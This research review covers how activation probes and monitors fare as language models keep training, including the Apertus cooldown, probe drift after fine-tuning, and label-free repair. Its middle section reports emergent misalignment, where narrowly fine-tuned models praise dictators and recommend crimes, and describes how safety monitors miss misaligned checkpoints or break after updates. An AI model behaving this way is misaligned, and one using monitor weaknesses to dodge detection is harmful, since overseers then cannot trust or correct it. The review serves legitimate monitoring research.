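Apertus is a family of open multilingual models from Switzerland. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that training ended with a distinct cooldown, which began after 13.5 of 15 trillion tokens and lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak. The 8-billion-parameter model was processing about 8.4 million tokens per step by then, so its cooldown took up roughly the last 179,000 steps, from about step 2,448,000 to step 2,627,000.

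Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, tested old probes across this period. Their probes use a model's hidden states on a benchmark question to predict whether the model will answer correctly. The probes are small transformers that use every layer, because linear probes had an average AUROC of only 0.58 in OLMo 3 7B.

The probes aged well. In OLMo 3, one trained at step 200,000 had an AUROC of 0.76 there and 0.75 at the last checkpoint. In Apertus-8B, a probe from step 400,000 scored 0.74 at the end, against 0.79 for a refitted one. That span includes the whole cooldown, but also two million steps before it. Neighbouring checkpoints are more informative:

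| Probe trained at step | Tested at step | Old probe's AUROC | Refitted probe's AUROC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 800,000 | 0.716 | 0.727 | 0.010 |
| 800,000 | 1,194,000 | 0.741 | 0.744 | 0.003 |
| 1,194,000 | 1,670,000 | 0.741 | 0.751 | 0.010 |
| 1,670,000 | 2,000,000 | 0.761 | 0.771 | 0.009 |
| 2,000,000 | 2,400,000 | 0.756 | 0.771 | 0.015 |
| 2,400,000 | 2,627,000 | 0.768 | 0.786 | 0.018 |

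The last row, which includes the cooldown, has the largest gap over the fewest steps. The gap grew because the refitted probe improved, while the old probe's score barely changed, from 0.771 at step 2,400,000 to 0.768 at the end. The model's chances of success became easier to predict, but only with a refitted probe.

A wider margin could explain this, but so could the new data, and the differences are small. One of the six benchmarks has only 64 test questions and counts for a sixth of the average, so a gap of 0.01 could be noise. The probe's target also changes between checkpoints, because the model may fail a question at one checkpoint and answer it correctly at the next. And a transformer probe that reads every layer may keep working after changes that would break a linear probe. I take the result as decent evidence against a collapse of this kind of probe, but very little evidence about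 how far any single direction turned.

### Separating the learning rate from the data

Apertus switched to its highest-quality data when its learning-rate cooldown began. *Power Scheduler* (2024) notes that many recent models bring in better data during cooldown. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the learning rate falls linearly to zero on a new mix of text, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a cooldown that again brings in higher-quality data. If a probe fails during such a stage, we can't tell from that run alone whether the new data or the falling learning rate was responsible.

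The larger Apertus model, with 70 billion parameters, could help partly separate the effects of the cooldown from those of the new data. Its cooldown also coincided with the new data, but its loss curve showed no clear change of slope and its benchmark scores showed no large jump. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that its peak learning rate, about a tenth of the smaller model's, was too low. In the river picture, a lower learning rate leaves less noise for the cooldown to remove. If concept directions still changed as much in the large model as in the small one, the data would be the more likely cause. The difference in size confounds this comparison, but it needs no new training because intermediate checkpoints of both models are public.

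A cleaner experiment would start four branches from one checkpoint in the constant phase, one for each combination of old or new data with a learning rate that stays constant or falls to zero. If the learning rate alone matters, lowering it should change the directions by a similar amount on either kind of data, and if the data alone matter, switching them should have a similar effect under either learning-rate schedule. A large change only in the branch with both new data and a falling learning rate would mean that the two interact, which seems quite possible. Dremov and colleagues found that the last batches of a cooldown have little influence on the final model because the learning rate is almost zero by then, so new data would have most of their effect early in the cooldown.

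The learning rate over a linear cooldown to zero sums to half that of a constant-rate branch of the same length, so the constant-rate branches should also be measured at their halfway point. Each branch also needs a second run with the data in a different order, to show how much directions differ because of noise alone.

Other researchers have already run most of the ingredients for other purposes:

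- *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) took checkpoints from the constant phase of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model and gave each its own cooldown of 5 billion tokens.
- *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) ran matching cooldowns on an OLMo-2 checkpoint and a twin trained on partly modified data.
- *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared schedules with and without decay, in both pretraining and midtraining.

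Running four conditions with two data orders each, at 5 billion tokens per branch, would take 40 billion tokens, less than 1% of what OLMo 3 7B used for pretraining. Each branch should be tested with a frozen probe from the starting checkpoint, using its original threshold, and a probe refitted for that branch.

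## Emergent misalignment: a reported sudden rotation in fine-tuning and its disputed replication

In OLMo 3, harm directions rotated most during supervised fine-tuning, but the checkpoints were too far apart to show how quickly. Studies of emergent misalignment track fine-tuning a few steps at a time. One study reported that a direction rotated suddenly as the model's behaviour changed, but a replication disputes the link between the two.

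### Narrow lessons, broad effects

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that a model picks up from narrow bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models on 6,000 coding examples with hidden security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that such models praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about topics unrelated to code. In the original study, 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of answers to a fixed list of 48. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither secure code nor insecure code presented as teaching material had this effect.

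Fine-tuning on bad advice can also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Every set of wrong answers had this effect, and the matching correct answers did not.

In most of these studies, another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The alignment cut-off can make a steady change look sudden. Suppose alignment scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and their average falls steadily from 60 to 50, 40 and 30. The share of answers scoring below 30 then rises from 0.1% to 2%, 16% and 50%.

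### Why a rank-one adapter has a direction to follow

Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights, so there is no single direction of change to track. Low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it, called an adapter:

W′ = W + s·BA

Here s is a fixed scale, B has r columns and A has r rows, and r is the adapter's rank. At rank one, B is a single column b and A is a single row a. For an input x, the adapted matrix then computes

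W′x = Wx + s·(a·x)·b

The vector a determines how strongly each input activates the adapter, and b is the direction of its output. Researchers can compare b across all saved steps without fitting a probe.

This is harder above rank one. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) notes that BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A) for any invertible matrix R, so very different pairs can produce the same update. For example, if two columns of B are at right angles, swapping them along with the matching rows of A leaves the model unchanged, but each new column has a cosine of 0 with the one it replaced. At rank one, R is a single number, so it can only rescale b or flip its sign.

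Larger adapters may also end up acting along one direction. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined the vectors that adapters added on a training example and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1.

### A sudden bend in the adapter's path

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) presents small, controlled examples of emergent misalignment. It finds that a single rank-one adapter is enough to cause it, and reports a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour. The paper links this transition to a sudden turn in the adapter's direction and a spike in the size of the gradient.

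Their measure of the turn compares three points on the adapter's path through training. If v(t) is the adapter's vector at step t, then

c(t) = cosine of [v(t−5) − v(t)] and [v(t+5) − v(t)]

A straight path gives −1, a right-angled bend gives 0, and a complete reversal gives +1. These values describe the path, which can bend even when the vector's own direction hardly changes.

| Motion of the adapter's vector | Change in the vector's own direction | c(t) |
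|---|---|---|
| It grows along a line through the origin | none | −1 |
| It moves from (1, 0) to (1, 10) in a straight line | 84° | −1 |
| A long vector takes small, independent random steps | very small | about 0 |
| A long vector jitters independently around a fixed point | very small | about 0.5 |

The last row can be derived by treating each checkpoint as a fixed vector plus independent noise. Both differences then contain the noise at step t, which accounts for half the variance of each, so their cosine is about 0.5 in high dimensions. An adapter that has finished most of its learning and started to jitter could therefore produce a sharp rise in c(t) without any new direction.

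Adapters also rotate during ordinary fine-tuning. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes part of this rotation to gradient noise, which has a larger effect at higher learning rates. A bend is therefore better evidence of misalignment if it does not appear in runs on harmless data with the same settings.

### The replication

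Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and risky financial advice. GPT-4o wrote a safe answer to match each risky one, making 6,000 pairs. The team trained the model in three phases, either risky-safe-risky or safe-risky-safe. They used a rank-one adapter in one set of runs and rank-32 adapters throughout the model in another.

Rao and colleagues did reproduce emergent misalignment. In the first risky phase, c(t) for the rank-one adapter also spiked, at step 200, but the spike did not match the change in misaligned answers. In the later phases, c(t) had many peaks and troughs, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The gradient had no clear spike apart from one near step 200 that they consider spurious.

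At first, the misaligned model also seemed to recover very quickly. Five training steps on 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and a second round of training on risky advice failed to bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After matching their lengths, the team could misalign the realigned model again.

Rao and colleagues conclude that rapid realignment largely disappears once length is controlled. Nadaf disputes this reading because, with matched lengths, misalignment still fell during the safe phase, and only the model's resistance to the second risky phase disappeared. The length difference was in the safe answers made for this study, so it does not undermine earlier demonstrations of misalignment. Wang and colleagues provide separate evidence of quick recovery, having fully suppressed misalignment from insecure code in GPT-4o with 200 benign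 examples.

### How far the two results conflict

| | Turner and colleagues | Rao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | the same |
| Data | harmful medical, financial or sports advice | risky financial advice, alternating with safe advice |
| Adapter followed | rank one | rank one and rank 32 |
| Course of training | towards misalignment | three phases in alternating directions |
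| Sign of a transition | a bend in the adapter's path | the same, leaving out very small movements |
| Link to misaligned answers | reported | not found |

Both studies found a bend, but their results conflict on whether it tracks misalignment. Rao and colleagues saw the clearest spike in the first risky phase, which most closely matches the original experiment. Later phases start with an adapter that earlier phases have already trained. If the original transition happens when an adapter first learns a useful direction, there is little reason to expect it again each time the data change.

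The evidence against a link is also weaker than it looks. Rao and colleagues compare the spike in the rank-one run with misalignment scores from the rank-32 run, and their gradient plot comes from the rank-32 run as well. The two adapters differ in size and learning rate, so they may not change at the same step. Rao and colleagues say that they judged only every 25th checkpoint, but the reported recovery by step 5 implies that they sometimes tested more often.

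Step numbers may not correspond between studies either. The replication used forty examples in five steps, or eight per step. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which copies Turner and colleagues' training settings for rank-32 adapters, uses 16 per step. If the original rank-one runs did too, step 200 in the replication and step 100 in the original come after the same number of examples.

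Nadaf objects that the replication has no repeated seeds, significance test or null model to show how often such spikes occur by chance. The objections are fair, but the same gaps make the replication's own spike hard to interpret. A better test would train rank-one adapters on the risky and safe answers separately, with several seeds each, and judge the models' answers at every checkpoint around the bend. If the bend appears at the same time in both sets of runs, it reflects how adapters learn and has no special connection to misalignment.

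### How suddenly behaviour changes

Other studies differ on how abrupt the change in behaviour is. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Until step 8 in one run, the larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, stayed about as aligned as a control trained on secure code. Its alignment then worsened sharply. By then it had learned 93% of the coding task.

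They estimated the onset by looking for the last checkpoint with no significant difference from the control. If the comparison had too little statistical power, a small early decline could go undetected and make the onset appear later than it was.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report a more gradual relationship in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* In most of their runs, including when they trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, misalignment rose logarithmically as the training loss fell. Misalignment can follow this smooth curve and still jump within a few training steps if the loss falls quickly.

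A method from physics can look for transitions without a measure of misalignment chosen in advance. In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) compare a model's outputs from several checkpoints before a given step with those from several checkpoints after it. Their score is 0 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if a perfect classifier could always tell them apart. A peak in the score marks a possible transition.

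In Pythia, some peaks came from a single odd checkpoint, and the outputs then returned almost to normal. Comparing the checkpoints on either side exposed these false transitions. The same check would help test whether an isolated spike in an adapter's path is also false.

Arnold and Lörch applied this kind of analysis to emergent misalignment in 2025. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's account of that work, changes in alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change in behaviour, and alignment degraded last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. A large change in the model's outputs or adapter could therefore come before the change in alignment and have little to do with it.

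### When an adapter turns but a concept does not

Even if the adapter's vector were confirmed to rotate, that would not show that an existing concept direction rotated, because the adapter's vector is a learned change to the weights, while a concept direction describes how activations differ between two kinds of input.

The equation for a rank-one adapter makes the relation explicit. Let u be the difference between the two class averages in the activations entering the adapted matrix. The difference in its output is then

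v = Wu + s·(a·u)·b

If a·u is zero, the adapter responds equally to both classes on average. It can shift all the activations and make a probe's threshold inaccurate, but the difference-of-means direction stays the same however far b rotates.

If a·u is not zero, the effect depends on the size of the adapter's contribution relative to Wu. Suppose Wu has length 4 and the adapter adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. If b then turns by 90 degrees while staying at right angles to Wu, the concept direction turns by only about 20 degrees. Later layers could increase or reduce this angle.

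Measurements of trained adapters also distinguish the adapter's update from the misalignment direction in activations. Nadaf cites a 2025 result from Soligo and colleagues, who computed the difference between the average activations of a misaligned model and the original model. This direction had a cosine of only 0.04 with the rank-one adapter's update. In 5,120 dimensions that is 2.9 standard deviations from chance, but the two directions are still nearly perpendicular. The changes they caused in later layers were more similar, reaching a cosine of 0.42 by layer 40.

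### Directions fixed before fine-tuning

Several experiments suggest that fine-tuning uses directions the model already has. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations and found a "toxic persona" feature that became more active in the misaligned models. Adding its direction to the original model caused misalignment. Subtracting the same direction from misaligned models suppressed the behaviour, so the direction remained useful after fine-tuning.

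Nadaf extracted a small set of persona directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any misalignment training. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the untouched model raised the rate from zero to as much as 45.4%. The removal also stopped the model from learning to give the narrow bad advice, so it may have removed a more general ability to play a bad character.

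In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked activations along fixed directions through the onset of misalignment. They extracted directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Every ten steps of fine-tuning, they measured how far the average activation had moved along each original direction. A classifier used these seven measurements to predict whether more than 6% of the model's answers were misaligned.

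On three held-out datasets, the classifier missed four of 217 misaligned checkpoints and wrongly flagged five of 251 others. With seven random directions instead, it missed 43.9% of the misaligned checkpoints. In the 24 runs that became misaligned, the warning came at the same checkpoint as the change in behaviour 16 times, earlier four times and later four times.

This is good evidence that the old directions still carried useful information across the onset, but it does not show that they stayed fixed, because Nghiem and colleagues did not extract new directions at each checkpoint and compare them. A monitor that tracks average movement could also keep working after an old probe had become worse at separating individual prompts.

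The movement built up over roughly 60 steps with adapters, but levelled off within ten in full fine-tuning, where all the weights can change. A monitor calibrated on adapters still ranked checkpoints from full fine-tuning well (AUROC 0.92 to 0.93), but its old threshold missed more than a fifth of the misaligned ones.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that training a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, on the same insecure code moved its activations towards a misalignment direction with an adapter and away from it with full fine-tuning. Only adapter training caused broad misalignment. A transition in a rank-one adapter may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when developers fine-tune all of a model's weights.

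## Old probes on later checkpoints: rotation, lost information and repair

Most probes have to classify single prompts, unlike the monitor of average activations that Nghiem and colleagues tested. In several 2026 studies, researchers fitted a probe or a sparse autoencoder at one checkpoint and ran it unchanged on a later one. The results ranged from complete failure to almost no loss of performance.

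### An old sparse autoencoder in Pythia-70M

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 3 of Pythia-70M at step 3,000 and applied it to the same layer at step 143,000, the end of training. Both checkpoints come after the turning point near step 1,000. The score was

explained variance = 1 − (squared reconstruction error) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

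| Old autoencoder applied to | Explained variance |
|---|---|
| Step 3,000 | 0.907 |
| Step 143,000 | −0.86 |
| Step 143,000, after one fitted rotation | 0.73 |

A score of −0.86 means the squared error was 1.86 times what the autoencoder would have got by guessing the average activation every time. McCann then used Procrustes alignment to rotate the new activations back towards the old ones, which undid 90% of the loss. The remaining error is about three times the error at step 3,000. The fit also centres the activations before rotating them, so part of the recovery may come from correcting the average.

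McCann reports the size of the rotation R as its distance from the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged. The distance was 16.81. To see what this means, expand the square. In d dimensions, ‖R‖² and ‖I‖² both equal d, so

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2·tr(R)

With d = 512, this gives

tr(R) = 512 − 16.81²/2 ≈ 371

The trace of R is the sum of its 512 diagonal entries, each of which is the cosine between an axis and its rotated version. The mean cosine is therefore 371/512, or about 0.72, which corresponds to a turn of 44 degrees. The trace is the same for any set of perpendicular axes, so 0.72 is also the expected cosine for a direction picked at random. A random rotation has a trace near zero and a distance of about 32, and McCann found an average distance of 31.99 between separately trained Pythia-70M models.

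We can infer little about any particular concept from the mean. The trace would be 371 if all 512 dimensions turned by 44 degrees, but also if 371 dimensions stayed fixed and the other 141 turned by 90 degrees. In the second case, some old probes would work perfectly and others not at all.

The distance also includes dimensions that the activations hardly use. McCann ran the same test on two late checkpoints of a tiny transformer with 64 dimensions. At the model's input, the rotation had a distance of 10.4, close to the random value of 11.3, yet the old autoencoder still explained at least 90% of the variance without alignment. The model has only nine meaningful tokens and six coordinates for position, so most of the 64 dimensions are probably almost empty at the input, and the data barely constrain the rotation in them.

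A probe might have still worked in Pythia where the autoencoder failed. An autoencoder reconstructs the whole activation, so errors in every direction add up, while a probe uses only one direction. If the classes are 4 standard deviations apart, a rotation that leaves a cosine of 0.72 between the old and new directions lowers a probe's accuracy only from 0.98 to 0.93.

The Pythia result comes from one pair of checkpoints at one layer, as McCann acknowledges. They are 140,000 steps apart, so the result can't show whether the space rotated steadily or in jumps. He and colleagues found that a sparse autoencoder fitted to the final output matrix of Pythia-160M similarly failed when applied backward, to early checkpoints.

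### When a rotation repairs only half

Even a short stretch of training can cause more than a rotation. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) fitted probes to small models and then kept training the models. The probes' performance fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps in all three runs.

Dingeto then fitted maps between old and new activations on the same inputs, without using labels. A rotation recovered about half of the lost accuracy, and an affine map, Ax + b, recovered all of it. The matrix A can stretch and shear the space as well as rotate it. Nearly all of the remaining repair needed a non-rotational change along only 16 to 64 directions (rank 16 to 64).

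The same paper contains a clear case of lost information. Dingeto trained Pythia-160M with extra outputs that kept 64 chosen words easy to decode from its activations, then removed these outputs and continued with ordinary training. For one group of the words, a refitted probe's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.83 within 250 steps and to 0.79 after 2,000, compared with 0.77 for a model that never had the extra outputs. Aligning the activations could not have repaired an old probe, because even a probe refitted on fresh labels no longer performed well.

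### Reinforcement learning on code

Ravulapalli and Chadha tested how well OLMo 3 7B keeps track of name-task pairs in a prompt. Each prompt assigned tasks to several names, followed by distracting words and a question about one name's task. They used a probe at the last token to identify the right task from 25 candidates.

The researchers fitted the probe to the base model and tracked its accuracy through reinforcement learning on code. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a refitted probe ended at 0.792. Refitting recovered 0.078 of the 0.150 lost, or about half.

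The frozen probe got worse at each successive sampled checkpoint. This fits steady drift, but it doesn't exclude a jump. The reported rank correlation of −1 depends only on the order of the scores, so it would be the same if nearly all of the decline happened between two neighbouring checkpoints.

Ravulapalli and Chadha are right not to attribute the half recovered by refitting to rotation and the rest to lost information. Refitting also corrects for changes in the average and scale of the activations, so rotation may not explain the recovered half. The evidence that information was lost is mixed, because another refitted probe, tested on held-out data, showed no clear trend over 2,400 steps.

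There is also a mathematical reason, which is that the two kinds of damage don't add up. Suppose training turns a concept direction by 60 degrees and also moves the class centres closer together, from 4 standard deviations apart to 3. The accuracy formula for two Gaussian classes gives:

| Distance between classes | Probe on the current direction | Probe 60° off |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.977 | 0.841 |
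| 3 | 0.933 | 0.773 |

The total loss is 0.204. The turn accounts for 0.136 of this (67%) if it comes first and 0.160 (78%) if it comes second. Only the final state is observable, so there is no unique answer to how much of the loss the turn caused.

A concept can also become easier to decode at a transition. In OLMo-2 7B, the accuracy of a refitted probe on the same kind of task rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning, while the model's own errors on 400 prompts fell from 194 to 58. Neither changed much in the later stages of post-training. A frozen probe whose score stays steady across such a transition could therefore seem to work well even though a refitted probe would do much better.

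### Monitors after quantization and fine-tuning

Duan ran a much larger test on two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. Linear probes at six layers monitored prompts for harmfulness, high stakes, personal information and requests that the model should refuse. Duan then updated the models in up to twelve ways and left the probes unchanged. Some updates were quantizations, which store numbers with fewer bits so that the model takes fewer resources to run. Others used low-rank adapters to fine-tune the model on general instructions, safety data or privacy data.

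The study counts a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop, and treats a probe below 0.70 as unusable.

| Update | Tests | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three kinds | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| Adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| Adapter merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| Adapter trained on a quantized model | 240 | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

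Merging an adapter barely changes what the model computes, and it made almost no difference to the probes. The damage therefore comes from the fine-tuning, not from how the adapter is served. The percentages are less precise than they would be if all the tests were independent, because each setting contributes five tests whose probes were trained on overlapping samples of the same data.

The four monitors differed greatly. The last column below shows the change that the AUROC formula for Gaussian classes predicts if every concept direction turns by 45 degrees.

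| Monitor | AUROC before | Median change | Large drops | Predicted change for a 45° turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | −0.082 |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | −0.074 |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | −0.050 |
| Requests to refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | −0.035 |

If all four directions had rotated by the same amount, the order would match the one observed, because probes with better separated classes tolerate more rotation. But the differences would be smaller, so the directions probably also rotated by different amounts. Duan suggests that personal information may lie along low-variance directions, which fine-tuning displaces more easily. Some of the adapters also retrained how the model handles such information. But training a behaviour doesn't always break the probe for it, since the refusal monitor stayed comparatively stable under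 safety fine-tuning.

A maintainer can partly predict which probes will fail. Duan trained models to forecast the change in AUROC from information available before testing the updated model, such as the type of update, the layer, the probe's original score and the spread of the activations. For a family of updates left out of training, the forecasts had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the real changes, compared with 0.58 for the best lookup table of past averages. For an unseen language model, the gap was much smaller (0.67 compared with 0.64), but the study included only two language models, so the forecasting models had little data to learn from.

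### Repair without labels

Since the information survived in most of the cases Duan checked, the maintainer can repair an old probe without the labelled data that retraining needs. The maintainer can run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fit a map from the new activations to the old ones, and apply the old probe to the mapped activations. This requires the old model or its saved activations on a fixed set of prompts.

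Of the 216 probes in this experiment, 111 had degraded enough to need repair, and the map repaired all of them. The standard was lenient, since a probe passed if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. Probes for personal information recovered much more than this standard required. Their AUROC had fallen by 0.13 to 0.15, and the map brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched prompts made the probes worse, so the repair depended on a real correspondence between the two sets of activations.

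A rotation can transfer probes better than a more flexible map. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) used rotations fitted on 600 unlabelled sentences to transfer probes between six different models. On most tasks where the label depended only on the prompt, difference-of-means probes kept at least 94% of their above-chance AUROC. More flexible maps matched the two models' activations more closely but transferred the probes less well, even when fitted on up to 20,000 sentences. These maps shrank some directions much more than others, which distorted the probe's direction.

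This seems to conflict with Dingeto's result, where a rotation was not enough. The studies differ in many ways, including whether the two models come from the same training run. A close fit between activations doesn't guarantee a working probe, so it is practical to try both kinds of map and compare the old probe's AUROC with each on a few labelled examples.

### A large turn with almost no loss

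Light fine-tuning with an adapter breaks many probes, but Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that heavier training was not worse. The study fitted probes for unsafe requests to four base models and applied them to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples.

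The direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the old probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The size of the turn did not predict the change in AUROC. By the formula for Gaussian classes, a 30-degree turn should lower a probe's AUROC from 0.90 to about 0.87. This loss was offset because the successors separated the classes slightly better than the base models did, and because part of the rotation in the reasoning models was probably in directions that don't affect the probe's score.

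Tsatsos also measured 38 control directions unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". In the reasoning models, these turned about as far as the safety direction. This is evidence of a broad change in the space, but it doesn't show that a single rotation explains all of it.

The probes' thresholds held up less well than their rankings. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound alarming in the base models, and 38% to 68% in the reasoning models. AUROC, which measures ranking independently of any threshold, changed by at most 0.042 on the same dataset.

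### Where in the prompt the probe reads

These studies probed different token positions. Duan read the last token of a prompt in chat format, where the model is about to answer. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of the request itself, with no chat format after it.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, shows why this could matter. Six base models and their post-trained versions judged whether a German text was written by a human or an AI. The prompt named these two options, then gave the text, the question and a cue for the answer. Laubrock fitted authorship probes to one version of each model and tested them on the other, in both directions. Laubrock first standardised each version's activations with their own mean and spread, so a shift or a change of scale can't explain a drop in probe performance.

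The score was d′, the distance between the two classes in standard deviations. It corresponds to δ in the formulas for Gaussian classes.

| Where the probe reads | Average loss in d′ from using the other version's probe |
|---|---|
| The text | at most 0.15 at any depth |
| The last position, upper third of the layers | 0.7 to 1.9 |

A fall in d′ from 2.5 to 1.2, for example, lowers AUROC from 0.96 to 0.80.

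In a transformer, activations at the text can't depend on a later question, although here the two options appeared before the text. Post-training mostly changed how the models used the text to produce an answer. Laubrock tested this in two models by copying activations from one version into the other while it processed the same prompt. From about the middle layers onward, copying activations at the positions after the text carried over the change in the model's judgments, while copying those at the text positions did not. In the lower layers, the positions before the text also contributed in both models, and the text positions contributed in Apertus.

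The small losses at text positions are weaker evidence of stability than they seem. On two of the three text collections, most probes already scored the maximum, so moderate damage would not have shown. But on the third, which consists of short chat messages, the largest loss for any model was only 0.16. At the last position, refitted probes also got worse after post-training in four of the six model families on at least one collection, so rotation does not fully explain the losses there.

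A probe for a property of the user's text should therefore read activations at the tokens of that text where possible. A probe for what the model is about to do may have to read the last token position, where it probably needs checking more often.

### How to diagnose a failed probe

The following tests run from cheapest to most expensive. All of them need a small labelled test set to score the result.

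| Test | If it restores the probe | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set a new threshold | the mean or scale moved | the ranking of examples has changed |
| 2. Fit a rotation on unlabelled prompts | the space turned, and the concept with it | the change includes more than a rotation |
| 3. Refit with labels | the concept is still linearly readable | the information is lost, non-linear or no longer matches the labels |
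| 4. Test without surface cues | the probe detects more than familiar words | the training examples need replacing |

A developer can **recalibrate the threshold** by running harmless prompts through the new model and choosing the value that gives the intended false-positive rate. These prompts should come from the traffic that the monitor will screen. A threshold that Tsatsos chose to catch 90% of unsafe prompts in one dataset caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts in another. If AUROC has fallen, a new threshold cannot restore the old performance.

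**Fitting a rotation.** Correcting the means and rescoring the probe first keeps the rotation from getting credit for the mean correction. The rotation R can then be fitted on one set of unlabelled prompts and checked on another. A restored probe doesn't prove that the whole space turned, because rotating one plane would also restore it if a single concept had moved into a previously empty dimension. A 90-degree turn of one plane has a distance from the identity of only 2 in any number of dimensions, compared with 16.81 in Pythia-70M. Unrelated control directions are a useful second check. If the rotation helps only partly, an affine map is the next thing to try.

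If **refitting the probe with labels** works after alignment has failed, the concept is still present but has moved relative to other concepts, or the unlabelled prompts didn't cover the relevant directions. The refitted probe should have access to every coordinate. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains that a rotation removes no information from such a probe's input, but can ruin a probe that reads only single coordinates.

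If refitting also fails, more examples and a non-linear probe are worth trying before concluding that the information is gone. The labels may also be out of date. Alpman and Altun transferred sycophancy probes between models. Their labels recorded whether a model would change its answer to please the user. Transferred difference-of-means probes had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.78 for probes trained on the target model. On one set of prompts, nearly all of the drop came from the two models behaving differently on the same prompt. In such cases the old labels describe the old model, so the new model needs new labels.

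**Removing surface cues** matters because a probe can score well at any earlier step while detecting the wrong thing. On Laubrock's short chat messages, a classifier that only counted words and word pairs reached a d′ of 1.73, while the typical probe reached 1.35.

Negation is a good test for truth probes. Laubrock fitted probes to simple statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China".

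| Model | d′ on negated statements, base model | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | −1.28 | 0.69 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −1.43 | 3.05 |

A negative d′ means the probe tended to rank false statements above true ones. In the base models, the probes apparently detected whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not". Probes fitted after fine-tuning, on the same simple statements, had a positive d′.

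This test should therefore include the old checkpoint. If the old probe already failed there, its later failure is not evidence that the truth direction rotated, and refitting it on the same simple statements may repeat the mistake. Adding negated statements to the training set is a better repair. Probes trained on such statements separated true negated statements from false ones almost perfectly in all six base models Laubrock tested.
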